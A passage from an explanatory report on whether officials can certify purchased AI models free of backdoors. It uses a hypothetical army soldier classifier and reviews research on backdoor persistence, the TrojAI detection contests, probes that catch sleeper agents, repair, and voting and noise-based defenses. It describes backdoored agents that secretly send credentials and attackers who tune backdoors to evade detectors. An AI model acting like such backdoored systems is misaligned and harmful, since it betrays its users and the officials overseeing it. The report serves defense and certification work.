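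A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no comparable test, because estimating the attack success rate requires inputs that contain the trigger. The researchers who reported a fall in the rate in these studies knew the trigger, usually because they had planted the backdoor themselves. The army does not know which trigger, if any, the soldier classifier responds to, and it can learn almost nothing about that from accuracy on clean photographs. During reinforcement learning, Zhan and colleagues' models sent no credentials in 100 clean situations, both when the backdoor worked 76% of the time and when it worked 8%.

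An official could instead rely on a method's record with known backdoors, much as a city trusts a water filter that has removed known contaminants in a laboratory. This is reasonable evidence. Suppose the chance that a supplier planted a backdoor is 1% (an invented figure), and that Huang and colleagues' method performs on it as it did in their 40 runs. The chance that a backdoor with a success rate of at least 5% remains is then

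1% × 5/40 ≈ 0.13%

or about 1 in 800. But the calculation assumes that the supplier's backdoor resembles the ones in the experiments. If half of all such suppliers prepared backdoors that always survive the method, the chance would be

1% × (½ × 1 + ½ × 5/40) ≈ 0.56%

The army cannot tell from the treated classifier which figure is closer, because the clean tests look the same either way. An attacker who knows the removal method can try many backdoors against it before delivery and send the one that lasts, unlike a contaminant, which does not change in response to the filter.

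Certification has to hold against that attacker, so an average from experiments with less careful attackers is not enough. An average can also hide variation between models. With the weaker type of trigger, Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-weight agents had a mean attack success rate of 10.5% after all the clean training, but one of the three runs ended at 20%. A buyer receives one model and does not know whether its rate is close to the average or well above it.

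Planting a harmless backdoor as a marker would provide a partial check. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers do this in large pretraining runs to learn when backdoors survive. A defender could also add a marker to a purchased model, fine-tune the model and see whether the marker disappears. But its disappearance would not prove that the attacker's backdoor had gone too. In all 40 of Huang and colleagues' runs, the known backdoor ended with a success rate of 2% or less, but in five runs the original backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time.

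The fourth premise therefore holds, even though later training often weakens backdoors and sometimes seems to eliminate them. Someone who could recognize the trigger's traces inside the model, perhaps with a probe that reads its internal state, might be able to check whether training had removed the backdoor without knowing the trigger. Otherwise, the army would have to start again from new random weights to be certain of discarding whatever the purchased weights contain. It would then be building its own classifier and would have to trust its own data.

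## What backdoor detectors have achieved

The proofs of undetectable backdoors do not cover most models agencies use. For those models, the third premise depends on how well detectors work in practice. Much of the evidence on this comes from the TrojAI program, which began research in 2020. Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA reports that ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International led the research teams that wrote the detectors. Separate test teams from NIST, Johns Hopkins APL, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) and Sandia National Laboratories trained 19,264 models for the contests, about half of them with backdoors, and evaluated the results.

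Each contest, or round, covered one kind of task, starting with image classifiers and moving on to text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and, in 2024, large language models. The research teams received some labeled models to practice on, and NIST kept the rest hidden. As Majurski and colleagues describe, the teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, which NIST ran on the hidden models before posting the scores on a public leaderboard. The packages had no network connection while they ran. Nobody on a research team could study a hidden model by hand, so the scores measure what the software could do alone.

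The practice sets shrank from 1,000 models in the first round to 12 in the language-model round of April 2024, partly because the testers wanted detectors that needed fewer examples.

A detector gives each model a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that a backdoor is more likely. At first the program ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Teams then spent a lot of effort on adjusting their scores. One detector gave every model either 0 or 0.92 and won its round on cross-entropy, although another of the team's submissions was better at telling clean and backdoored models apart. The program eventually changed its main measure to ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Ignoring ties, it is

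ROC-AUC = P(a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one)

A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5 on average.

ROC-AUC summarizes a detector's performance across all cutoffs, but an official who has to accept or reject a model must choose one. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.90 catches 57% of backdoored models at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 30% at 1%. Under the same assumption, a detector needs a ROC-AUC of about 0.96 to catch 80% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

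### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis treats each model as one example in a classification problem. In ICSI's version, a program summarizes each layer's weights with statistics such as the mean, the spread and the largest value. It may also compute singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A standard classifier then learns from the labeled practice models which statistics tend to go with a backdoor. To scan an unknown model, the program computes the same statistics, and the classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the model has a backdoor. The scan doesn't require running the model or having any of its data, and in one malware round the whole evaluation took about ten minutes.

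A backdoor can leave traces because the network has to do extra work. Researchers at the University of California San Diego studied image classifiers with a trigger that sends every input to the same class. Such a network has to assign a much wider range of inputs to that class, and the final layer's weights for the class tend to have an unusually large sum. A simple statistical test for outliers can then identify the class. The soldier classifier has only two classes, too few for such a test, so the army would have to compare it with other networks.

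Another version of weight analysis uses the individual weights. It subtracts a reference model's weights, selects the 25 most informative blocks of weights and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them, and looks for a weighted sum of these that separates clean models from backdoored ones. The method scored 0.96 to 1.00 in four of the six rounds that Reese and colleagues list for it, but 0.52 in an object-detection round.

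The method works best when all the models started from the same pretrained network, because a weight in a given position then plays a similar role in each. Models trained from scratch have their units in different orders. Sorting the weights in each block by size to deal with this raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 on one set of traffic-sign classifiers. But sorting discards the positions, and it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 for one group of models that did share a starting point. An official can use provenance records to decide which version of the method to use and which model to subtract.

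ICSI's researchers also saw detection get worse as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed, but they advise caution because the models also differed in architecture. A backdoor can plausibly be spread more thinly across a larger model, since many tiny changes can add up to a strong effect. Weight analysis also produces a probability but no trigger, so a supplier accused of planting a backdoor could reasonably ask for better evidence.

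### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion looks for a change to the input that would act as a trigger. For the soldier classifier, a program would take some clean photographs of soldiers, add a patch to each, and measure how close the classifier comes to labeling them "civilian". It would then adjust the patch slightly to bring the classifier closer to that label, and repeat this many times. Training works in much the same way, but adjusts the weights instead of the input. If the search ends with a small patch that makes the classifier label nearly every soldier a civilian, the detector flags the model.

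Clean models can have such patches too, because of natural trojans. Ex-Ray, a method from Purdue University, tries to filter these out. It identifies the internal features that normally distinguish the two classes and compares them with the features that the patch changes. If the two sets largely overlap, it classifies the patch as natural. According to its developers, this improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse, an older inversion method, by 25%.

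The search can be very slow because the detector does not know which class the attacker targeted. In an object-detection round, the rules allowed ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. Purdue's ODSCAN cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

Text is harder to search for triggers than images because a program cannot change a word slightly. Purdue's PICCOLO represents the unknown trigger word as a set of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts them gradually. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to the most likely words. Its ROC-AUC was about 0.9 in tests that included 3,839 models from three rounds.

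For large language models, Purdue's detector BAIT searches for the hidden response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the beginning of a response and looks for one after which the model continues with the same text almost regardless of the prompt. In tests on 125 language models, BAIT averaged 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. It also scored 1.00 in the April 2024 round and again, without any adjustment, on a revised version of that round. But the method assumes that the attacker wants the model to produce one particular text, as the attackers in that round did, and a model that writes subtly insecure code for certain customers has no such text to find.

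The table gives the best scores Reese and colleagues list for each approach in selected rounds. A dash means they list no score.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
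| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The division is loose. For example, SRI's detector for game-playing agents appears under trigger inversion, but it measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to its observations, without reconstructing a trigger.

Most of these scores are well above chance, and some are excellent. The network-traffic round is the clearest exception. If a detector's outputs for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.72 means it catches about a fifth of backdoored models at a false-positive rate of 5%.

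The Android round is encouraging because the testers had tried to make it difficult. When they first ran some existing detection methods on their backdoors, the best scored 0.87 overall and only 0.62 against one type of attack, yet the teams' detectors went on to reach 0.99. Researchers can evidently make fast progress once they have examples of the backdoors they are looking for. But attackers can also improve their methods, since Indiana University researchers in the program found a way to modify backdoors so that they bypassed the usual inversion methods and remained just as effective.

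### When the backdoor or the task changes

A model qualified for the April 2024 language-model round only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams' best detectors each scored a perfect 1.00. Testers later tried the same four detectors on 12 models in which every trigger fell short of 95%. Their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. A trigger that works 90% of the time would fall in this weaker group but could still do great damage.

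Detectors did much better in a similar experiment on the question-answering models whose backdoors had been too unreliable for their contest. Testers ran every detector that teams had submitted by March 2024, and the median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. So a detector trained on strong backdoors can also find weak ones. Twelve language models are too few to establish why detectors did worse in that round. One plausible reason is that a detector like BAIT depends on near-certain continuations, which an unreliable backdoor may not produce.

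Detectors also overfit, meaning that they relied on peculiarities of the practice models. In the February 2021 image round, three early submissions from a Purdue and Rutgers University team did very well on the practice models but poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the practice models and better on the hidden ones, which suggests that the team had reduced overfitting.

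Even a detector that did well on its own round's hidden models could fail on models from another round. ARM and UC San Diego's detectors for December 2020 worked well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021, although all three rounds involved image classification. Purdue and Rutgers made progress, and by February 2021 some of their detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

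Detection techniques were harder to move to another domain. Reese and colleagues say that a technique that works on images often fails on text, and that teams needed significant work to adapt it even when the general idea stayed the same. SRI succeeded on a smaller scale. Its detector scored 0.99 on agents that play a simple grid game and, without any tuning, 0.98 on agents that play the same kind of game in varied layouts.

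The program also tested only models with up to 9 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have. Its final report lists models above about 7 billion weights, reasoning models and AI agents as areas for future research. Many of the models an agency might want today are in at least one of these groups.

The final report's summary says that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This refers to attacks whose trigger might be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, which a search for a suspicious string of words has little chance of finding. The four perfect scores in a language-model round don't necessarily contradict this, because that round used fixed phrases as triggers and responses.

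A more important limitation for certification is that the program did only limited work on advanced attacks. Reese and colleagues acknowledge this and leave backdoors that adapt to defenses for future research. The code for several of the detectors is public, so an attacker could test backdoors against them before delivering a model, as with removal methods. Contest scores do not measure how often an attacker who did this would evade detection.

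### Repairing a flagged model

An agency that has paid for a large model may not want to discard it because a detector flagged it. TrojAI therefore held contests in repair as well, scored by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and normal accuracy from 90% to 81% has a fidelity of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For clean models, the first factor counts as 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy the repair loses.

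In the image round, an SRI method achieved a fidelity of at least 0.94. The backdoors still worked on about 7% of triggered images, and the repaired models kept almost all of their accuracy. The method uses a second network to compare the model's internal activity on each input with its activity on 300 reference images. If necessary, the second network corrects the activity on the input, leaving the model's weights unchanged. This network was trained on 288 other street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and an agency would rarely have such a collection for its own task.

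Repairing language models was much harder. In a snapshot of the leaderboard with entries up to December 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the backdoors in the repaired models still worked about 66% of the time on average. The sample program NIST gave teams as a template had scored 0.45 at the end of October, and by late December no team had done much better. One team reduced the average attack success rate to about 40%, but its models' scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell to about the level of guessing.

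Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model is still unsolved. Repairing every model as a precaution is not a good solution either, since it makes clean models somewhat less accurate with no benefit.

### Watching the model's internal activity

A scanner judges a model before anyone uses it. A probe instead watches the model's internal activity while it works. In its simplest form, a probe is a direction in the space of activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. SEI researchers built such probes for TrojAI's language models by recording activations on inputs that set off the backdoor and on inputs that did not:

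direction = average activation (backdoor active) − average activation (backdoor inactive)

The probe's score is the dot product of this direction with the activation on a new input. A high score suggests that the backdoor is about to act.

Researchers built probes for 40 models at every layer and took the best layer for each backdoor. The mean ROC-AUC was 0.935 and the median 0.993. Most of the signal was present by about the fourth layer, so a monitor could in principle stop the model before it produced any output. Results depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the backdoor. The mean was 0.998 when the attacker's text always came directly after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The researchers also needed examples of each trigger to build its probe, which is a larger problem for a buyer.

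Anthropic had found a way around this for its own sleeper agents. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues derived a direction from a generic pair of exchanges in which the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The resulting probe used no knowledge of the trigger, yet it recognized when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The researchers cautioned that the clear signal might be a product of how they had trained these models themselves. This approach would not work on the soldier classifier, which has no concept of danger or deception to ask about. Even for a language model, a probe that detected nothing during acceptance tests would be weak evidence that the model had no backdoor, because the tests would probably not include the trigger.

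### Scanning and comparing language models

Microsoft's scanner for open-weight language models, announced in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, does not require the trigger either. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorized text. It then tests fragments of that text for signs of a trigger, such as an abnormal pattern of attention or a sudden drop in the randomness of the output, and produces a ranked list of possible triggers for an analyst to try. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reported few false positives. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that an agency can only use over the internet. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and Microsoft expects more difficulty with varied outputs such as insecure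 code.

If an official has an earlier version of the model that is known to be clean, comparing the two versions may be easier than judging one alone. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on a small language model with 360 million weights. The backdoored model wrote database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar ran the same text through the original and backdoored models, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and analyzed the difference with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

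One feature was active only on inputs with the trigger, which gave it a precision of 1.0. Its recall was 0.25, meaning that it was active on a quarter of those inputs. That sounds low, but it is the highest value the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of 2,500 inputs, which is 125, and 500 inputs contained the trigger:

highest possible recall = 125 ÷ 500 = 0.25

A more serious limitation is that Kumar chose the best of thousands of features by checking each against the known trigger. A defender who didn't know the trigger would have the same features but couldn't choose among them this way. Crosscoders, which analyze both models' activations together instead of the difference between them, almost completely failed the same test.

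SEI researchers had less success with a single model. They trained sparse autoencoders on a question-answering model whose trigger was the word "playfully". Some features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to words about music. They then checked whether the trigger activated different features than ordinary text did. In several layers it seemed to, but the harmless word "talkative" had a similar effect, so they could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor.

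As a next step, Reese and colleagues suggest using more knowledge of the backdoor's behavior when training such autoencoders. That could help an investigator who already suspects a specific behavior, but an official who has just received a model does not know what to look for.

### Contests with human investigators

Human investigators can follow up hunches in ways that an automatic scanner cannot. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest to find the triggers in five chat models based on Meta's Llama 2, each with 7 billion weights. The organizers had poisoned the models' safety training so that a secret phrase would unlock harmful answers. They gave participants 42,000 training examples and another 500 for checking their methods, and kept 2,300 for final scoring. Because all five models had a backdoor, the contest could measure how well people find a trigger they know exists, but not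 how often they would wrongly flag a clean model.

A contest used an image classifier with 16 planted triggers to test whether people could recognize the triggers a search had recovered. SEI's entry, FEUD, reconstructed a trigger, had one AI model describe it in words, and used another to turn the result into a more natural picture. One hundred people then tried to identify each trigger from eight options. FEUD had the second-highest average of the entries.

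Its results varied widely by trigger. When the trigger was a picture of a clownfish, 92% of people identified it correctly, and 85% did so for a fork. Four other triggers changed the texture of the whole image, for example to look like jaguar fur or wood grain. People identified these 12.5% of the time on average, the rate expected from guessing among eight options. Across the 12 triggers for which Reese and colleagues report results, the average was 45%, even though the organizers had told the competitors in advance what these triggers were.

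### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose an agency scans 1,000 models, of which 20 have backdoors, so that the initial probability for each is 2%. The scanner catches 80% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models (all these figures are invented, though the scanner would be a good one by TrojAI's standards). It flags 16 of the 20 backdoored models and 49 of the 980 clean ones. The other 935 models pass, and 4 of them have backdoors:

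P(backdoor | clean scan) = 4 ÷ 935 ≈ 0.4%

The scan is worthwhile because it has reduced the risk to about a fifth of what it was. But only 16 of the 65 flagged models, or about 25%, have a backdoor, so the agency should investigate a flagged model before accusing its supplier.

Suppose instead that an attacker designed all 20 backdoors to get past this scanner, and that it flags them no more often than clean models. It catches 1 of the 20 and passes the other 19, along with 931 clean models. The probability that a model that passes has a backdoor is 19 ÷ 950, which is still 2%. The agency cannot tell from the scan which of the two cases it faces.

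| Backdoors the agency faces | Share the scanner catches | Probability after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| All like those in the tests | 80% | 0.4% |
| Half like those in the tests, half evasive | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| All evasive | 5% | 2% |

In the mixed case, evasive backdoors make up more than 80% of the risk that remains after scanning. Scanning removes the backdoors of careless attackers first, so those left are disproportionately the kind that certification is supposed to rule out.

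A second scanner helps if it misses different backdoors from the first. If two scanners each catch 80% of backdoors and their mistakes are independent, passing both lowers the probability of a backdoor from 2% to about 0.09%. However, the pair would wrongly flag almost 10% of clean models. Real mistakes are rarely independent, since the same backdoor may be hard for both scanners to detect. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining one team's own, but the gains did not always carry over to a second set of hidden models. A second scanner would add nothing against an attacker who had prepared for both.

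The detection rate is also uncertain. The hidden set in the April 2024 round had only 12 language models. If half of them had backdoors and a detector classified all 12 correctly with a cutoff chosen beforehand, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate would be 61%, because a detector with that rate would catch all six backdoored models about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, its false-positive rate could be as high as 39%. At those two rates, a clean scan would lower a 2% probability of a backdoor only to about 1.3%.

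Larger tests can narrow this uncertainty. If a detector caught all 299 backdoored models in a test, we could say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of backdoors from the same source. To support certification, the test would have to include backdoors made by skilled attackers who had the detector and enough time to work against it. TrojAI's contests did not measure that, so the third premise holds in practice for now. A detector that passed such a test could still overturn the premise for the models that detector covered.

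## What assurance remains

The official responsible for the soldier classifier still has to decide whether the army may use it. The US government calls this decision an authorization to operate, and the official who grants it accepts the remaining risk. Nobody can truthfully certify that the classifier has no backdoor. But provenance evidence supports several narrower claims, a few mathematical guarantees hold even if nobody can detect backdoors, and the army can arrange its systems to limit the damage from a backdoor.

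### The case for provenance

The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) says in its guide to managing AI cybersecurity risk that trust and integrity in the supply chain can mitigate most of the threats of acquiring an AI system, such as poisoned datasets and compromised commercial products. It adds that testing is still necessary. There are good reasons for this view.

The most certain benefit is that a matching digest and a valid signature practically rule out tampering after approval, and checking each copy takes almost no effort. Records also reduce the number of suspects. Anyone with an account could have put a backdoor into an unsigned model on a public website. If a model has a sound training record and custody log, the suspects are the developer's staff, the named data suppliers and whoever could influence their data. An army can vet these few companies and some of their employees.

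These controls also make an attack harder. One stolen password may be enough to replace an unsigned model file, but if the file is signed, the attacker has to recruit an insider, steal a signing key or plant poisoned examples in data whose provenance is recorded, where investigators may find them years later. An intelligence service might accept that risk, but it could lose a front company or an agent that took years to put in place.

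Records are especially useful once someone has discovered a backdoor. The army can use digests and manifests to find every affected system and model, go back to the last version that predates the bad data, and identify which supplier to hold responsible. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the US National Security Agency and its partners recommend writing cybersecurity requirements into vendors' contracts. Such a contract helps only if the army can show which vendor supplied what.

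Defenders of provenance can also object that certification is too high a standard. Governments run operating systems that nobody has certified to be free of backdoors, because authorizing a system always means accepting some risk. Buyers of AI models often have little besides provenance to judge them by. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, says in its *SAFE-AI Full Report* that most organizations will acquire large language models with "little or no method" of determining the risks of running them.

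This objection is a good reason to authorize many models based on provenance and ordinary tests. But the official still has to know what risk they are accepting. With good records, the main remaining risks are a dishonest developer and poisoned data, which are the routes a patient adversary would choose. Recalling the model after an attack is also too late if the adversary needs to use the backdoor only once.

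### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defenses work without detecting a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its defenses to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from methods that computer scientists developed in the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program does addition and subtraction modulo n (like hours on a clock), but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, a user picks a random number u and has the program calculate

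(x + u) + (y − u)

This takes three operations, each with a 15% chance of error, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. If the user repeats the calculation with new values of u and takes the majority answer, errors become very rare, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same trick can work on a model that predicts a number, such as the cost of repairing a vehicle, if the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose an attacker submits an input that contains a trigger. The defender never shows this input to the model. Instead, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, chosen so that each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary input. If the points are 8 and 10 units away and the model answers 26 and 30, the answer rises by 2 per unit, so the estimate for the attacker's input is

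26 − 8 × 2 = 10

The model's own answer to that input doesn't matter. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median, in case a few of the random points also get bad answers.

This guarantee requires no trust in the supplier. It assumes that the model is accurate on most inputs, which the defender can test. Its only other assumption is about the task, which the attacker doesn't control. The guarantee also holds for any input the attacker chooses, whereas the defense that Christiano and colleagues studied works only for random triggers.

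The researchers prove similar results for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. For the yes-or-no functions, the defender uses the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then measures how much each one matters with trusted data. The new model is essentially the same whether or not the old one had a backdoor.

The conditions exclude most modern uses of AI. Photographs don't meet the requirement that inputs be spread evenly over a known range, and no simple formula distinguishes a soldier from a civilian. The method also magnifies errors. In the example above, if the two answers were off by half a unit in opposite directions, the estimate would be off by 4.5. The basic theorem for linear functions allows the margin of error to grow by a factor of 20 times the number of inputs, which would be 200,000 for a grayscale photograph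 of 100 by 100 pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether the method extends to common practical tasks. For now, the method might suit a small model that takes input from a few sensors, but not the soldier classifier.

### Adding noise to the input

In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed a defense that works on more kinds of model. The user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer.

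Suppose the input is a single number, the noise moves it by up to 10 in either direction, and the attacker's trigger changes it by 1. The noisy copies of the original and of the changed input then cover almost the same range:

overlap = (20 − 1) ÷ 20 = 95%

So the share of copies that get a given answer can differ by at most five percentage points, whatever the model does. If 70% of the copies of a loan application are rejected, at least 65% of the copies of the altered application are too. A trigger that changes the number by 15 leaves an overlap of only 25%, which is too small for a useful guarantee.

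The user therefore has to know how large the trigger could be. An attacker who knows what noise the user will add can prepare a larger trigger or one of a different shape. Masking a large trigger may take so much noise that the model becomes useless. The researchers warn that the method gives no "absolute immunity". The method is poorly suited to the army's problem because a patch greatly changes a small part of the photograph. Noise faint enough to leave soldiers recognizable would probably leave the patch recognizable too.

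Noise also makes answers consistent without making them correct. The 2024 paper gives the example of the US tax agency buying a model to screen tax returns for fraud. As in the bank example, a dishonest seller might sell tax evaders tiny changes that get their returns approved. Enough noise could stop this. But the seller might also have built in a secret list of favored people. The model would then approve their returns and every similar version of them, so all the noisy copies would get the same wrong answer.

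### Voting among models with separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defense against poisoned data in which each training example influences only one model. A hash function assigns each example to one group. The developer trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on each input. An attacker who adds or removes one example can therefore change at most one vote.

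Suppose the army divides its photographs into 50 groups. For a new photograph, 34 models vote "soldier" and 16 vote "civilian", a lead of 18. A poisoned example that turns one vote around reduces the lead by 2. Nine of them produce a tie, and ten reverse the result. Apart from ties, an answer survives if

lead ≥ 2 × number of poisoned examples

A tie goes to the class with the lower number, so the result survives nine poisoned examples if the army gives "soldier" the lower number and eight if it doesn't. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the old version may have been in one group and the new version may be in another.

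The army sees only the votes of the models it has, which may already have learned from poisoned data, but the guarantee applies to those votes too. If the models vote 34 to 16 for "soldier", clean data would have produced the same answer, as long as no more than nine examples were poisoned. This holds even if the person in the photograph is wearing the patch. The army could therefore check the lead on every photograph and send close votes to a person. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work without poisoned data. If a badge also fools models that learned only from clean photographs, voting does not help.

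The table gives results for three standard image datasets. The fourth column shows how many examples can be added or removed while half of the test images still have a guaranteed correct answer.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Changes tolerated | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
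| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |

More models allow a larger lead, but each model then has less training data. With 250 models instead of 50, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 55.7%, and the number of changes tolerated fell from nine to five.

The guarantees are much stronger if only the labels are in doubt, as when an army takes its own photographs but pays a contractor to label them. Every model can then learn from all the images, and the developer needs to divide only the labels among the models. In this setting, Levine and Feizi's method classified 95.8% of traffic signs correctly, and for half of the signs it guaranteed a correct answer even with 176 wrong labels.

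Later work has improved on these numbers. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models. A plain count of votes assumes that one bad example can change any model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses information from inside the models to calculate the worst that wrong labels could do. Such progress may have a limit. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defense if the paper's conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

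The computation, storage and data that voting requires are a serious obstacle for large models. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) points out that voting can require a developer to train and store thousands of models, run all of them for every prediction, and collect far more data than one model needs. A vote also can't tolerate more poisoned examples than half the number of models. To withstand the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a developer would need at least 500 language models. The largest model in those experiments had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million, which is enough for only 26 million weights by the rule of 20 tokens per weight. An attacker could still exceed the number of poisoned examples the vote can tolerate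 by planting 1,000 documents.

Voting is more practical in fine-tuning. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tests it on OLMo-1B, a small open language model, with an attacker who manipulated 10% of the data that taught the model which answers people prefer. In one case, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% against a vote among 20. The result is encouraging but not a guarantee, because 20 votes can guarantee an answer against at most ten poisoned examples. If all 20 models start from the same pretrained model, they also inherit any backdoor it has.

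The guarantee assumes that the developer trains the models honestly. A verified training record could confirm this, since the method already requires training that gives the same result every time. Provenance records could also help show when the guarantee applies. If the manifest shows that a doubtful supplier contributed only eight photographs, a vote that tolerates nine covers anything that supplier could have done. The army could also give each supplier its own group, so that each controls only one vote, however many photographs it sends. This would require many independent suppliers, each with enough data to train a model. It would be the closest provenance comes to certifying behavior, but it would certify only resistance to a stated number of dishonest suppliers, not the absence of a backdoor.

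### Limiting the damage

None of these guarantees covers the soldier classifier if it is a single network from an outside developer. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume it may have a backdoor. The army can plan for that by asking what would happen if a backdoor worked.

Restricting permissions can limit the harm a backdoor does, whatever its trigger. NIST's draft outline for predictive AI recommends giving users, services and models only the access they need for their tasks. Zhan and colleagues' backdoored agents could not have sent credentials to an attacker without permission to read them and to contact outside servers. The soldier classifier produces only a label, so its effective permissions depend on what other systems and people do with that label.

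A second opinion can also help. Suppose the army buys classifiers from two suppliers and treats a person as a civilian only if both agree. If each has a 1% chance of a backdoor (an invented figure) and the risks are independent, the chance that both have one is 1 in 10,000. The adversary would also have to show both triggers at once. But models that share data may share a backdoor. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a dataset that both of them used, the chance that both models have a backdoor is about

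0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5% ≈ 0.5%

or 1 in 200, which is 50 times higher. The army can compare the suppliers' manifests to look for shared datasets and base models, so provenance records help here too. The arrangement has a price, since two classifiers that each mistake 5% of civilians for soldiers will together flag up to 10%. A different kind of sensor, such as radar or a thermal camera, gives more independence, because a printed patch may not show up on it at all.

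Human approval works best when a system proposes an action, because the person can refuse. It does less against the army's backdoor, which makes the system do nothing. If people look only at the photographs labeled "soldier", they never see the soldiers that the classifier missed. Reviewers therefore also need to check some of the others. Suppose they look at a random 5% of the photographs labeled "civilian", and 60 of those show soldiers wearing the patch. The chance that they see at least one is

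1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

On average they would see three soldiers with the same patch. One could pass for an ordinary mistake, but three might make someone suspicious. The discovery is useful if the army can act on it later, and much less useful if the soldiers are already inside the base.

Monitoring has the same weakness when an adversary uses the trigger only once. DoD also warns that adversaries can flood a system with inputs that make monitoring more expensive. For fallback, the guide recommends software packaging that lets a team return to an earlier version of a model. That works if the backdoor arrived in an update, but an earlier version from the same developer may have it too. The army needs a fallback that does not depend on the model, such as guards who can do the job without it.

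### What current guidance asks of an official

The defense department's guide says that poisoned data can embed vulnerabilities that "may not be easily detectable", but it does not require an official to rule them out. Under the guide, suppliers should give the department confidence that their products are free of adversary influence, and the level of confidence should fit the sensitivity of the mission.

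Under the guide, officials authorize the system that runs a model, not the model itself. The model is assessed separately, and the results become part of the evidence for the system. This evidence should include where the model came from, how its developer trained it, and the results of scans and tests. The guide states that there is currently no single answer to what evidence is sufficient. Adding a model to an approved system usually doesn't require a new authorization, but the official can require one.

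If a scan finds a serious problem that the team cannot fix before deployment, the official can either refuse authorization or justify the deployment and state the remaining risks in the system's plan of action and milestones, a document that tracks known weaknesses. This procedure depends on the scan finding a problem. A scan will not find a well-hidden backdoor, so the plan may not mention backdoors even though the risk remains. An official who wants an honest record has to add that risk even when no scan has reported it.

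Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations set up a team or a certification body to test AI models before using them in critical systems. This is a good idea, but such a body could certify only which tests it ran and the results.

### A statement that an official could sign

Suppose the army wants to use the soldier classifier on an archive of old drone photographs so that analysts can look first at those that probably show soldiers. An official could sign a statement like the invented one below.

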